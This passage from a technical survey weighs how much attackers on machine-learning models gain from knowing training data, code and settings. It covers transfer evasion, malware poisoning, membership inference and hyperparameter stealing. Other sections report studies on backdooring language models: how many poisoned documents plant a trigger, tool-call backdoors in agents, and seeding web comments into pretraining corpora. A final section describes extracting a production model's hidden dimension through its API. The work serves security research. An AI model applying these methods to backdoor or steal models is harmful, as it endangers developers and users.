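| Surrogate | Images from FaceForensics++ | Images from Celeb-DF-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| The target detector itself | 85.7% | 53.0% |
| A detector with another architecture | 68.7% | 55.8% |

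Serrano and colleagues trained all the detectors, both surrogates and targets, on FaceForensics++. In the right-hand column, which they call "cross-dataset", only the images under attack came from the other collection. They infer from this column that attackers can do substantial harm without access to the defender's data distribution, but the attacker had the target's training set in all four cells. Lacking that set therefore can't explain the 33-point drop in the first row. In the left-hand column, which is more useful here, an attacker who has the exact training set but the wrong architecture still succeeds 68.7% of the time, 17 points less than one who has the detector.

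### Quality, quantity and access to the target

Suya and colleagues sort black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, by how much each answer reveals (the label, the top few scores or all the scores), and by the quality and quantity of the attacker's auxiliary data. They judge quality by how much that data overlaps with the target's training set. They treat public pretrained models as a separate resource, because an attacker can download one without having any suitable data.

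Their main finding about data is that many combinations have had little attention, so published success rates can be a poor guide to how much the data helps. They demonstrate the problem with another kind of information, the top few scores that some services return. They adapted existing methods into the best attack so far on such services, but it still did worse than attacks that use only the label. Anyone with the scores also has the label, so researchers hadn't learned to use the extra information well. Low success for attackers with plentiful but partly overlapping data could have the same cause.

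Suya and colleagues also found that some papers make unfair comparisons, introducing an attack that uses more knowledge than the older ones it claims to beat. In one case, they let the older, query-based attack use surrogate models too, and the claimed improvement disappeared. Some of the apparent progress in attack methods may therefore come from extra data or models.

An attacker who can query the target model can have it label new inputs, as in the attack on MetaMind's network, and fine-tune a pretrained surrogate on those labels. The quality of the attacker's initial data then matters less.

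### Why some poisoners need to read the data

Every poisoner needs write access to the training data. Some also need to read the clean data (everything in the training set that the attacker didn't put there), depending on how the poison works.

Write $D$ for the clean data and $P$ for the poison. An attacker who optimises the poison wants the $P$ that gives the greatest success $S$ after training:

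$$\max_{P}\ S\big(\theta(D\cup P)\big),\qquad \theta(D\cup P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P}\ell\big(h_\theta(x),y\big)$$

The clean data is part of the problem because it limits how much the poison can influence the parameters. An attacker without $D$ has to solve the problem with substitute data and hope that the result transfers to the real training run. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) studies this transferability for both evasion and poisoning.

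StingRay, a poisoning attack by Suciu and colleagues, shows how an attacker can use training data. Suppose the attacker wants a detector to accept a malicious Android app. StingRay picks a similar but harmless app from the attacker's data and adds a few of the malicious app's features to it, such as a request to read the user's contacts. It checks that the altered app would not noticeably reduce the detector's general accuracy. Then it retrains the attacker's own copy of the detector with the altered app included, and repeats the process until the copy accepts the malicious app. The attacker doesn't choose the labels, so each altered app must still look harmless to whoever labels it.

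The attack thus uses data as raw material, to check for side effects and for a trial run. Suciu and colleagues tested it on a detector of Android malware and on a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs, counting a success only when the attack worked on the attacker's copy and then on the target:

| Attacker's data | Photograph classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training set | 70% | 50% |
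| Part of it | 68% (35,000 of 50,000 images) | 27% (8,514 of 85,148 apps) |
| Other data, smaller set | 69% (45,000 images, most from the training set) | 21% (8,514 apps, none from the training set) |
| Other data, larger set | 62% (50,000 images, most from the training set) | 29% (43,865 apps, none from the training set) |

In the malware column, an attacker with a tenth of the target's training set had a success rate of 27%, compared with 21% for one with the same number of apps from outside the set but from the same distribution. Having five times as many of these outside apps raised the rate to 29%. All three attackers did much worse than one with the whole training set. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a poisoned app works best when the harmless app it was made from is also in the target's training set, because the two then push the detector in the same direction.

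For photographs, the attacker's knowledge of the training data made little difference, probably because of how the poison was introduced. The malware detector was trained from scratch on the poison and all the clean data together. Suciu and colleagues instead updated an already trained photograph classifier with small batches in which an eighth, a half or all of the images were poisoned, so the rest of the training set could do much less to counteract the poison. A developer who continually updates a model on new submissions may therefore gain less from keeping the old training data secret than one who retrains from scratch.

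Simple poisons, such as the photographs of dogs with yellow squares, labelled "cat", don't require the attacker to solve the optimisation problem. Hardly any clean photograph contains such a square, so training on the clean data does little to undo the rule that a yellow square means "cat". The attacker needs to know what an acceptable photograph looks like and how to get it into the training set, but not which other photographs the set contains.

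### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

Backdoors in language models are often of this simple kind. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many poisoned documents such a backdoor needs. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and twice as much data. They repeated each combination of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

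Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger.

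With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave it no visible protection. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. How the poisoned examples were constructed did not depend on the clean data in either experiment.

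This undermines threat models that state the attacker's power as a percentage of the training data. If a backdoor needs $n^*$ documents and the training set has $N$, the attacker must control the share

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{n^*}{N}$$

which shrinks as the training set grows. Earlier work on pretraining assumed, for example, that the attacker controls 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that comes to 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many as the 250 documents contain. For the smallest model it is about 29 times as many. An evaluator who fixes the percentage thus gives the attacker far more documents against the larger model. The evaluator may also conclude that poisoning a large model is impractical because nobody could write so much text.

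The figure of 250 documents does not apply to every attack, so a threat model for backdoors should give the number of documents along with the size of the training set and the behaviour the attacker wants.

In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, none of 161 fine-tuning runs reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the training set. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was higher. The share did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden, because models trained with too little clean data showed the bad behaviour without the trigger.

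Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) measures how often fine-tuned models answer in German after poisoning. Qwen3-8B answered in German at most 4.0% of the time after fine-tuning on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding clean data raised the rate, but when there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data lowered it again. An attacker using a poison like this would benefit from knowing how much clean data the developer uses, even without seeing any of it.

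Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors before the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and left open whether the backdoors would survive it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows a 4-billion-parameter model through those later stages. With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus poisoned, the share of cases in which the attack worked at least once in 32 tries rose from 0.2% after pretraining to 20.0% after the last stage. This was a single training run with far more poison than 250 documents, so it doesn't show that a backdoor planted with 250 would survive.

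Percentages remain useful when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens at random and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

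The damage grows as a power of the share, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the clean data does dilute the poison, because the model learns from it what the attacker is trying to spoil.

Counting documents also leaves out the difficulty of getting them into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the corpus would therefore have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages ($250/0.0013$), which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. Knowing which sites a developer collects and how it filters them could raise that chance and save the attacker much of this work. An attacker could know this without having a copy of the training set.

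### When weights or queries make the data redundant

For evasion, an attacker who has the model's weights gains little from also knowing the training set. The formula for projected gradient descent (PGD) contains the parameters, the image and its label, but no training examples. The attacker still needs the images to alter, but usually has them.

Plentiful queries can also make knowing the training data less valuable. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attacker who relied on queries did better than the one who had the training set and a near copy of the network. Data matters more as queries become scarce. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who can't query the victim's detector and so depends on a surrogate, which requires suitable data or a suitable public model.

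Poisoning is different because the attacker acts before the final weights exist. The weights of an earlier version, or queries to it, show how that version behaves, but not how much the poison will affect the next training run relative to the clean data. Knowing the training set therefore still helps an attacker who optimises poison for a model trained from scratch. An attacker who plants a simple backdoor does not need the data, the weights or query access, provided enough poison gets into the training set.

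Keeping the training data secret therefore helps a developer most when the model is private, answers few or no queries and is regularly retrained from scratch, as some malware detectors are. It helps much less when a language model is trained on public web pages, because a backdoor attacker only needs to be able to write to some of those pages.

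## How much knowing the training code and settings adds

A developer can also keep its training code and settings secret. In evasion, attacks through a copy of the CIFAR-10 network worked much better when the copy had been adversarially trained, like the target, but adversarial training is a much bigger change than, say, a different learning rate. The best measurements of the effect of ordinary settings come from membership inference, where many attacks begin by training dozens or hundreds of shadow models to imitate the target.

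### Shadow models

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. A model's predictions tend to be more confident for records in its training set than for others, but the pattern differs from model to model. To learn the pattern, the attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of other records, labels the outputs "in" or "out", and trains a classifier, the attack model, to tell them apart. The attacker can then query the target with a person's record and pass the output to the attack model to predict whether the record was in the target's training set.

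This works only if the shadow models behave like the target, so the attacker has to train them in a similar way. That is easy for someone who knows the architecture and the training algorithm, but Shokri and colleagues also found a way to do it without knowing either. At the time, Google and Amazon offered services that trained a model on a customer's data and gave the customer access to it. Google disclosed neither the type of model nor its settings, and Amazon let customers adjust only a few settings. Shokri and colleagues trained their shadow models by uploading their own data to the same service that had produced the target. On shopping records, with 20 shadow models, their median precision (the share of flagged records that really were in the training set) was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default configuration, compared with 50% for guessing.

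These attackers could run the training procedure but not read its code. A threat model that only rules out knowledge of the training code would not cover them.

### The likelihood ratio attack

A confident answer is weak evidence of membership, because some records are easy. A classifier may be 99% sure about an ordinary photograph of a cat whether or not it trained on that photograph. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore judge each record by its own standard. Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps:

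1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
2. Ask each shadow model for its confidence $p$ in the record's correct label, and rescale it to $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the rescaled ones roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the models that had the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$, and another to the values from the models that didn't.
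4. Query the target $f$ about the record $(x,y)$, rescale its confidence in the same way, and compare how likely this value is under the two distributions:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N\big(\phi(f(x)_y);\ \mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}}\big)}{\mathcal N\big(\phi(f(x)_y);\ \mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}}\big)}$$

Here is an invented example with eight shadow models:

| Shadow models | Confidence in the correct label | Rescaled | Mean | Variance |
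|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the record | 98.2%, 98.2%, 99.8%, 99.8% | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Trained without it | 73.1%, 73.1%, 95.3%, 95.3% | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the target is 98.9% confident, which rescales to 4.5. That is half a standard deviation from the "in" mean and two and a half from the "out" mean, so

$$\Lambda=\frac{e^{-(4.5-5)^2/2}}{e^{-(4.5-2)^2/2}}=e^{3}\approx 20$$

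The target's answer is about twenty times as likely if the record was in the training set.

An attacker can use the same shadow models to test many records by training each model on a random half of a pool of data, so that each record is in about half of the models' training sets. An "offline" version that takes less computation uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be if the record were not in its training data.

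The training procedure matters because the attacker uses it to train every shadow model. Suppose the developer augmented the photographs by flipping and shifting them, but the attacker doesn't. The attacker's models will then fit their training records more closely, and the two means might be 7 and 3 instead of 5 and 2. The same answer from the target now gives $\Lambda=e^{-2}\approx 0.14$, so the attacker mistakes a member for a non-member.

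### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

Researchers used to score membership inference by its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues show the flaw in this by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

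Something similar happens with the simplest real attack, which flags records as members when the target has a low loss on them. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy, it was right about 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members.

Carlini and colleagues therefore fix the false-positive rate, the share of non-members the attack wrongly flags, at a low value such as 0.1%. They then report the true-positive rate, the share of members it correctly flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the simple attack found no members, the method of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3% of them, and LiRA with 256 shadow models found 8.4%. LiRA found 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and 1.4% on a small language model. The three methods had similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, at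 59.4%, 59.6% and 63.8% respectively.

This choice of score also affects how much the training settings seem to matter. To identify a few members with near certainty, an attacker needs good estimates of the far ends of both distributions. Imitating the training run badly can distort those far ends while hardly changing the average.

### What happens when the attacker guesses wrong

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA with wrong guesses about the training of CIFAR-10 classifiers. They used 64 shadow models per attack, varied one thing at a time and measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

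| What the attacker guesses | Options | Effect of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Three sizes of a plain convolutional network and three of a wide residual network | Very small if the guess is a similar network |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent with or without momentum, or Adam | Very small |
| Data augmentation | None; mirroring; mirroring and shifts; mirroring, shifts and blanked-out patches | The largest of the three |

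In another test, the targets were CIFAR-10 classifiers that somebody else had trained and published. The attacker had the training code but not always the right architecture. Against a ResNet-34, a residual network with 34 layers, the true-positive rate was 5% with shadow models of the same architecture and 4% with 18- or 50-layer versions.

Augmentation probably mattered most because the attacker uses it both to train the shadow models and to choose which altered versions of an image to send to the target. If the developer trained on mirrored and shifted copies of a photograph, the target will be unusually confident about those copies too. With 256 shadow models, LiRA found 5.6% of members when it queried only the original image, 7.5% when it added the mirror image, and 8.4% with 18 versions. In the test of wrong guesses, the attacker used the same guess for both purposes, so the result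 doesn't show which use the wrong guess harmed more. Mirroring is so common that an attacker might well try it without inside information.

An attacker who makes several mistakes at once could do much worse than these tests suggest. The tests also didn't vary the learning rate or the number of epochs (passes over the data).

Two years earlier, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had reached a broader conclusion in *ML-Leaks*. They report that one shadow model works about as well as ten, and that shadow models with different architectures and parameters give comparable results. They even trained a shadow model on posts from internet newsgroups and used it to attack a CIFAR-100 image classifier. The attack found 93% of the members, and 94% of the records it flagged were members.

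However, their target was easy to attack. It classified only 22% of new images correctly, so much of what it had learned must have been particular to its training images. Its confidence differed so clearly between members and non-members that the attacker hardly needed a good imitation of the target. Salem and colleagues also trained the target with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising. This reduced the precision of their attack with a shadow model trained on similar data from 95% to 61%, while the target's accuracy fell only from 22% to 21%. They also tested on equal numbers of members and non-members without requiring a low false-positive rate. Their results are good evidence that settings matter little against a badly overfitted model, but they provide little evidence about identifying members of a better one with confidence.

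### Choosing settings by matching the target's answers

An attacker who doesn't know the settings can try to choose good ones. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, studied this for transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network trained on a large public dataset and fine-tunes it on a small private one. They fine-tuned two networks, a residual network and a vision transformer, on 50 or 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The attacker knew the architecture and had similar data, but didn't know the learning rate or the batch size (the number of images processed at each training step).

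An attacker who doesn't know the training settings can assume that the developer wanted an accurate model and tune each shadow model for accuracy. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this attacker found on average only a quarter as many members as one who knew the true settings.

Pradhan and colleagues had more success by matching the target's behaviour. Their attacker tunes for accuracy on several samples of data, but treats the resulting settings only as candidates. For each candidate, the attacker trains at least one shadow model and compares its answers with the target's answers on the same data. The attacker summarises each set of rescaled confidences by a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_T$ and variance $\sigma_T^2$ for the target and $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S^2$ for the shadow model, and measures how far apart they are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

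$$\frac12\left[\frac{(\mu_S-\mu_T)^2}{\sigma_S^2}+\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2}-\ln\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_S^2}-1\right]$$

If all the variances are 1 and the target's mean is 4, a candidate with mean 4.5 scores 0.125 and one with mean 6 scores 2. The attacker picks the candidate with the lowest average score and trains all the shadow models with it.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this attacker found nearly as many members on average as one who had the true settings. In one of the weaker cases, with the residual network, it found 88% as many. The method also did well in a small test on networks trained from scratch to recognise handwritten digits. It chose learning rates close to the true ones, so it also partly recovers the hidden settings.

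Tuning for accuracy fails partly because two models with different settings can be equally accurate but differ in confidence. The attackers who tuned for accuracy also gave each shadow model its own settings, and Pradhan and colleagues suspect that this spread out both distributions and made them overlap. An attacker who tuned once and used the same settings for every shadow model might have lost less than three quarters of the members.

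Pradhan and colleagues conclude that keeping hyperparameters secret gives no additional privacy unless the developer used differential privacy, in which case their method did somewhat worse than using the true settings. That conclusion is too strong for what they tested, because their attacker had to find only two numbers and knew the range of each. When they also hid the number of epochs, which could be anything from 1 to 200, the method lost much of its power. They report the true-positive rate as "0.62× lower", which could mean a loss of either 38% or 62%. Their method also takes more computing, since they estimate that the attacker must train about 1,000 models or more, while LiRA with known settings needs 256.

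Hiding the architecture weakened the attack much more. With the wrong architecture, the attacker's true-positive rate fell by nearly 93%, even with matched settings. In LiRA's test on published classifiers, it fell by only a fifth. The gap probably comes from how the attacker's network differed from the target's. Carlini and colleagues swapped one residual network for a shallower or deeper one and trained both from scratch. Pradhan and colleagues used networks from two different families and, in this test, trained only the last layer of each. An attacker with the wrong architecture therefore also started from a different pretrained network, which produced different features for every image. When a developer fine-tunes a public model, knowing which model it is may help an attacker far more than knowing the learning rate.

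### When the target is hard to attack anyway

Membership inference can also fail because the target model reveals little about its training set. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier tests exaggerated LiRA's success by attacking overconfident models. In their version of the original set-up, the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 93.6% of new images correctly, but its average loss on new images was 71 times as high as on its training images.

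They compared it with a classifier trained with stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising. For this classifier they used more kinds of augmentation, added dropout and doubled the penalty on large weights. They also fine-tuned a different, pretrained network with similar precautions. For each of the three set-ups they trained 256 models and attacked each one using the other 255 as shadow models. The attacker thus knew the architecture and all the settings, and lacked only the random numbers and the exact choice of training images.

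The table gives the results at an intended false-positive rate of 0.1%. Precision depends on how common members are among the records the attacker checks, so it has two columns:

| Target | Accuracy on new images | Members found | Precision if 10% of records are members | Precision if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 10.2% | 92% | 51% |
| Stronger regularisation | 94.1% | 2.8% | 73% | 22% |
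| Regularisation and pretraining | 97.0% | 0.6% | 37% | 5% |

To show how the last column is calculated, suppose an attacker checks 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training set. Against the original set-up, the attack flags about 102 members and 100 of the 99,000 others, so about half of the people it flags were in the training set. Against the regularised and pretrained model, it flags about 6 members and 111 others, so anyone it flags could plausibly deny having been in the data.

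None of this decline comes from missing settings, because the attacker had them in all three rows. The two causes are easy to confuse. Suppose that a researcher attacks an overfitted model $m_0$ with the true settings and then a well-regularised commercial model $m_1$ with guessed ones. Write $R(m,s)$ for the true-positive rate against model $m$ with shadow settings $s$, and mark the true settings with a star. The drop between the two attacks then splits into

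$$R(m_0,s_0^*)-R(m_1,s)=\big[R(m_0,s_0^*)-R(m_1,s_1^*)\big]+\big[R(m_1,s_1^*)-R(m_1,s)\big]$$

Only the second bracket measures what the developer gains from secrecy. Jebreel and Sánchez measured the first as 7.4 percentage points, the difference between the top two rows of their results. Pradhan and colleagues measured the second on their own targets, where it ranged from almost nothing to most of the attack's success. Their figures may not apply to Jebreel and Sánchez's models, which were each trained on about 25,000 images. Pradhan and colleagues used 50 or 100 images per class, and small training sets make memorising more likely.

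Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA while varying both the augmentation used to train the target model and the attacker's guess about it. A correct guess helped the attacker, but models trained with stronger augmentation were harder to attack even when the attacker knew about the augmentation.

Jebreel and Sánchez suggest that developers monitor the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. Across 41 configurations, models with a higher ratio were more vulnerable to LiRA, while those with a ratio below 2 leaked much less. The gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data is a poorer guide, because Carlini and colleagues found one model that was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap.

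### Advantages that the tests gave every attacker

Even the attackers with wrong settings had help that a real attacker would lack. Carlini and colleagues, like most researchers, used the true list of the target's training records to find the threshold at which exactly 0.1% of non-members are flagged. A real attacker has to take the threshold from shadow models, and it may not suit the target.

Jebreel and Sánchez tried both methods at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Each target had only about 25,000 non-members, and 0.001% of that is a quarter of an image. A threshold set with the true list therefore had to exclude every non-member, which made the precision 100% by construction. With thresholds from shadow models and 1% of records being members, average precision was 95% for the original set-up, 67% with stronger regularisation and 49% with pretraining as well.

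Results varied widely between targets, which these averages don't show. For the strongly regularised models, the average false-positive rate was 0.033%, or 33 times the intended rate, and the standard deviation was fourteen times that average. A few of the 256 targets must have produced far more false alarms than the rest, and an attacker wouldn't know whether their target was one of them.

If a threshold can fail to carry over between models with identical settings, it will probably fail more often when the attacker has the settings wrong. The tests by Carlini and colleagues measured how well a badly informed attacker can separate members from non-members, but not whether that attacker would know which threshold to use. They may therefore understate how much knowing the settings helps.

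Another advantage comes from the data. In LiRA's main experiments, the target and the shadow models all trained on random halves of one pool, and Jebreel and Sánchez did the same. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, show that this makes models look more alike than they would if each had fresh data. When each training set contains $N$ records from a pool of $N_+$, the part of the variance that comes from the choice of data shrinks by the factor

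$$1-\frac{N}{N_+}$$

With half of the pool, this factor is 0.5. The two distributions become narrower but their means stay the same, so an attacker can tell them apart more easily. If all the variance comes from the choice of data, the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations, grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.5}\approx1.41$. For example, an attack that would rank a random member above a random non-member 69% of the time would appear to do so 76% of the time.

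Carlini and colleagues had found that LiRA did just as well when the attacker's training data and the target's had no images in common. But in that test they drew 50,000 images at a time from a collection of about 270,000, which makes the factor about 0.8, so the bias would have been hard to see. The bias affects attackers with the right settings and attackers with the wrong ones, so comparisons between them are probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

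### Whether the same records are at risk each time

Auditors sometimes use LiRA to pick out the records that most need protection. This makes sense only if another training run would expose the same records. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their experiment on CIFAR-10 twelve times with identical settings but different random numbers. Each run again involved 256 models, and they counted a record as flagged if the attack correctly identified it as training data for at least one of the 128 models trained on it.

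| Intended false-positive rate | Flagged in at least one run | Flagged in all twelve | Overlap across all twelve | Average overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 4,833 | 367 | 7.6% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 18,132 | 2,748 | 15.2% | 52% |

The overlap is the number of records flagged in every run, divided by the number flagged in at least one. Requiring only one success in 128 lets in many borderline records, but requiring more raised the overlap only slightly. In a version of the test that excluded any record with a false alarm, the overlap rose from 1.9% to at most 3.2%.

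Changing the settings reduced the overlap further, from 7.6% across twelve identical runs to 2.5% across sixteen runs with four different configurations. This comparison overstates the effect of the settings, because each additional run can remove records from the set that all runs flag but cannot add any.

LiRA's ranking of the records was much more stable than its list of records above a threshold. Between two runs with identical settings, the rankings of all 50,000 records had an average correlation of 0.83. On average, 330 of the 500 records ranked most vulnerable in one run were also in the top 500 in another, and most of the others fell just below the cut-off. An auditor who wants to protect the most exposed records could therefore take a longer list from the ranking or combine several runs.

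An attacker faces only one trained model, and the people it exposes are still exposed even if another training run would have exposed others instead. An average success rate can hide these people. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment in which the average true-positive rate was 4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the rate for some individual records reached 99.9%.

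## Whether undisclosed details can be recovered

Keeping a training detail secret helps only while attackers can't work it out. Researchers who assume that attackers know everything except a declared secret expect most details to come out eventually, whereas in a survey of real attackers, an unpublished setting would count as something they lack. An itemised threat model lists the settings separately from the weights and the data, but withholding a setting makes no difference if the attacker can compute it from the other items on the list.

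### Computing a setting from the weights and the data

Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, recover the strength of regularisation, here a penalty on large weights. Their simplest case is ridge regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. If the rows of $X$ are the training examples, $y$ holds the correct answers and $w$ the weights, training minimises

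$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the secret setting. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so after dividing by 2,

$$-X^\top(y-Xw)+\lambda w=0$$

This gives one equation per weight, and $\lambda$ is the only unknown for an attacker who has the weights and the training data. Multiplying by $w^\top$ and rearranging gives

$$\lambda=\frac{w^\top X^\top(y-Xw)}{w^\top w}$$

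Suppose a model has one feature and two training examples, $x=1$ with $y=2$ and $x=2$ with $y=4$. Without a penalty the weight $w$ would be 2, but the trained weight is 1. The errors $y-xw$ are then 1 and 2, so the penalty strength is $\lambda=(1\cdot1+2\cdot2)/1=5$.

On three real datasets, Wang and Gong's estimates for regression methods were off by less than one part in 10,000. They also attacked Amazon's machine learning service. Amazon told customers that the service used logistic regression but didn't disclose the weights or $\lambda$. Wang and Gong trained a model on 3% of their data, worked out its weights from 200 queries, computed $\lambda$, and used it to train on all the data. This cost $0.16 instead of $1.02 and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But they were customers who had supplied the training data themselves, and an outsider would first have to get it.

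The formula also assumes that training reached the minimum. If the developer in the example had stopped at a weight of 0.9, the formula would give $5.5/0.9\approx6.1$, so a 10% error in the weight would become a 22% error in $\lambda$. Developers of large neural networks usually stop before the gradient is zero, and augmentation and dropout change the loss from step to step. The only neural networks Wang and Gong tested were small, with one hidden layer. They also tested rounding the weights to one decimal as a defence. On one dataset, rounding multiplied the estimation error for ridge regression by about $10^{11}$, but for lasso, a similar method with a different penalty, the error stayed below roughly 0.1%.

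The method can recover only settings that appear in the objective, which doesn't include the learning rate. In ridge regression, every learning rate that reaches the minimum produces the same weights, so nobody could infer the rate from the weights. The attacker must also know the learning algorithm, because two algorithms with different settings can produce identical weights.

### Predicting settings from a classifier's answers

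An attacker without the weights or the training data can compare the target with models whose settings are known, as Pradhan and colleagues did when they matched shadow models to a target. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, did this on a large scale. They trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits with varied settings, which took 40 days of computing on a graphics processor. They discarded those with accuracy below 98% and combined some of the others into ensembles, ending up with 11,282 models. They sent 100 images to each of 5,000 models and trained another network, the metamodel, to predict twelve attributes of a model from its answers. These are some of the results on 1,000 other models:

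| Attribute | Guessing | 100 ordinary images | 100 specially designed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether training used dropout | 50.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Optimiser | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% |
| Which part of the dataset it was trained on | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

Models with different settings tend to give different answers on the designed images. All these figures are for a target that returns probabilities. When it returned only the most likely digit, the average for ordinary images fell to 39.5%, barely better than guessing, because good classifiers mostly agree on the digit. A single designed image for each attribute still achieved 52.7%.

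When the targets used an optimiser and a batch size that none of the metamodel's training models had used, the metamodel kept 70% of its advantage over guessing on the other attributes. But every model had the same learning rate and trained for the same number of epochs, so the experiment provides no evidence that an attacker could recover either. The experiment was feasible only because each classifier took about five minutes to train.

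To test larger classifiers, Oh and colleagues used 19 public ImageNet models from five families of architectures. With 100 queries, they identified the target's family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then built adversarial examples on other models from the predicted family, and the target misclassified 85.7% of them. The rate was 86.2% when they used the true family and 82.2% when they used a mixture of families, so knowing the family added only four percentage points in this test.

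### The dimensions of a language model

Companies often keep the size of their language models secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used linear algebra to find one dimension, the hidden dimension or width, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Before a language model chooses the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It computes the $l$ logits by multiplying a vector of $h$ numbers by a matrix $W$ with $l$ rows and $h$ columns. The width is $h$, which is much smaller than $l$. One version of the public model LLaMA, for example, has $h=4096$ and $l=32{,}000$.

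Suppose an attacker sends $n$ prompts and puts the resulting logit vectors side by side in a matrix $Q$. If the columns of $H$ are the corresponding hidden vectors, then

$$Q=WH,\qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q)\le h$$

The rank is the number of columns that are not weighted sums of the others. With $h=2$, every output after the first two would normally be a weighted sum of those two, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The attacker therefore keeps adding prompts until the rank stops rising, which normally happens at $h$. Rounding errors obscure the true rank, so the attacker computes the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model, the position of the drop was within one of the true width, 2,048.

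OpenAI's interface didn't return all the logits. It returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but users could add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The attackers raised four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token. The gap between a raised token's log-probability and that of the reference token, minus the bias, is the difference between their original logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the whole vector, up to a constant. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

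| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
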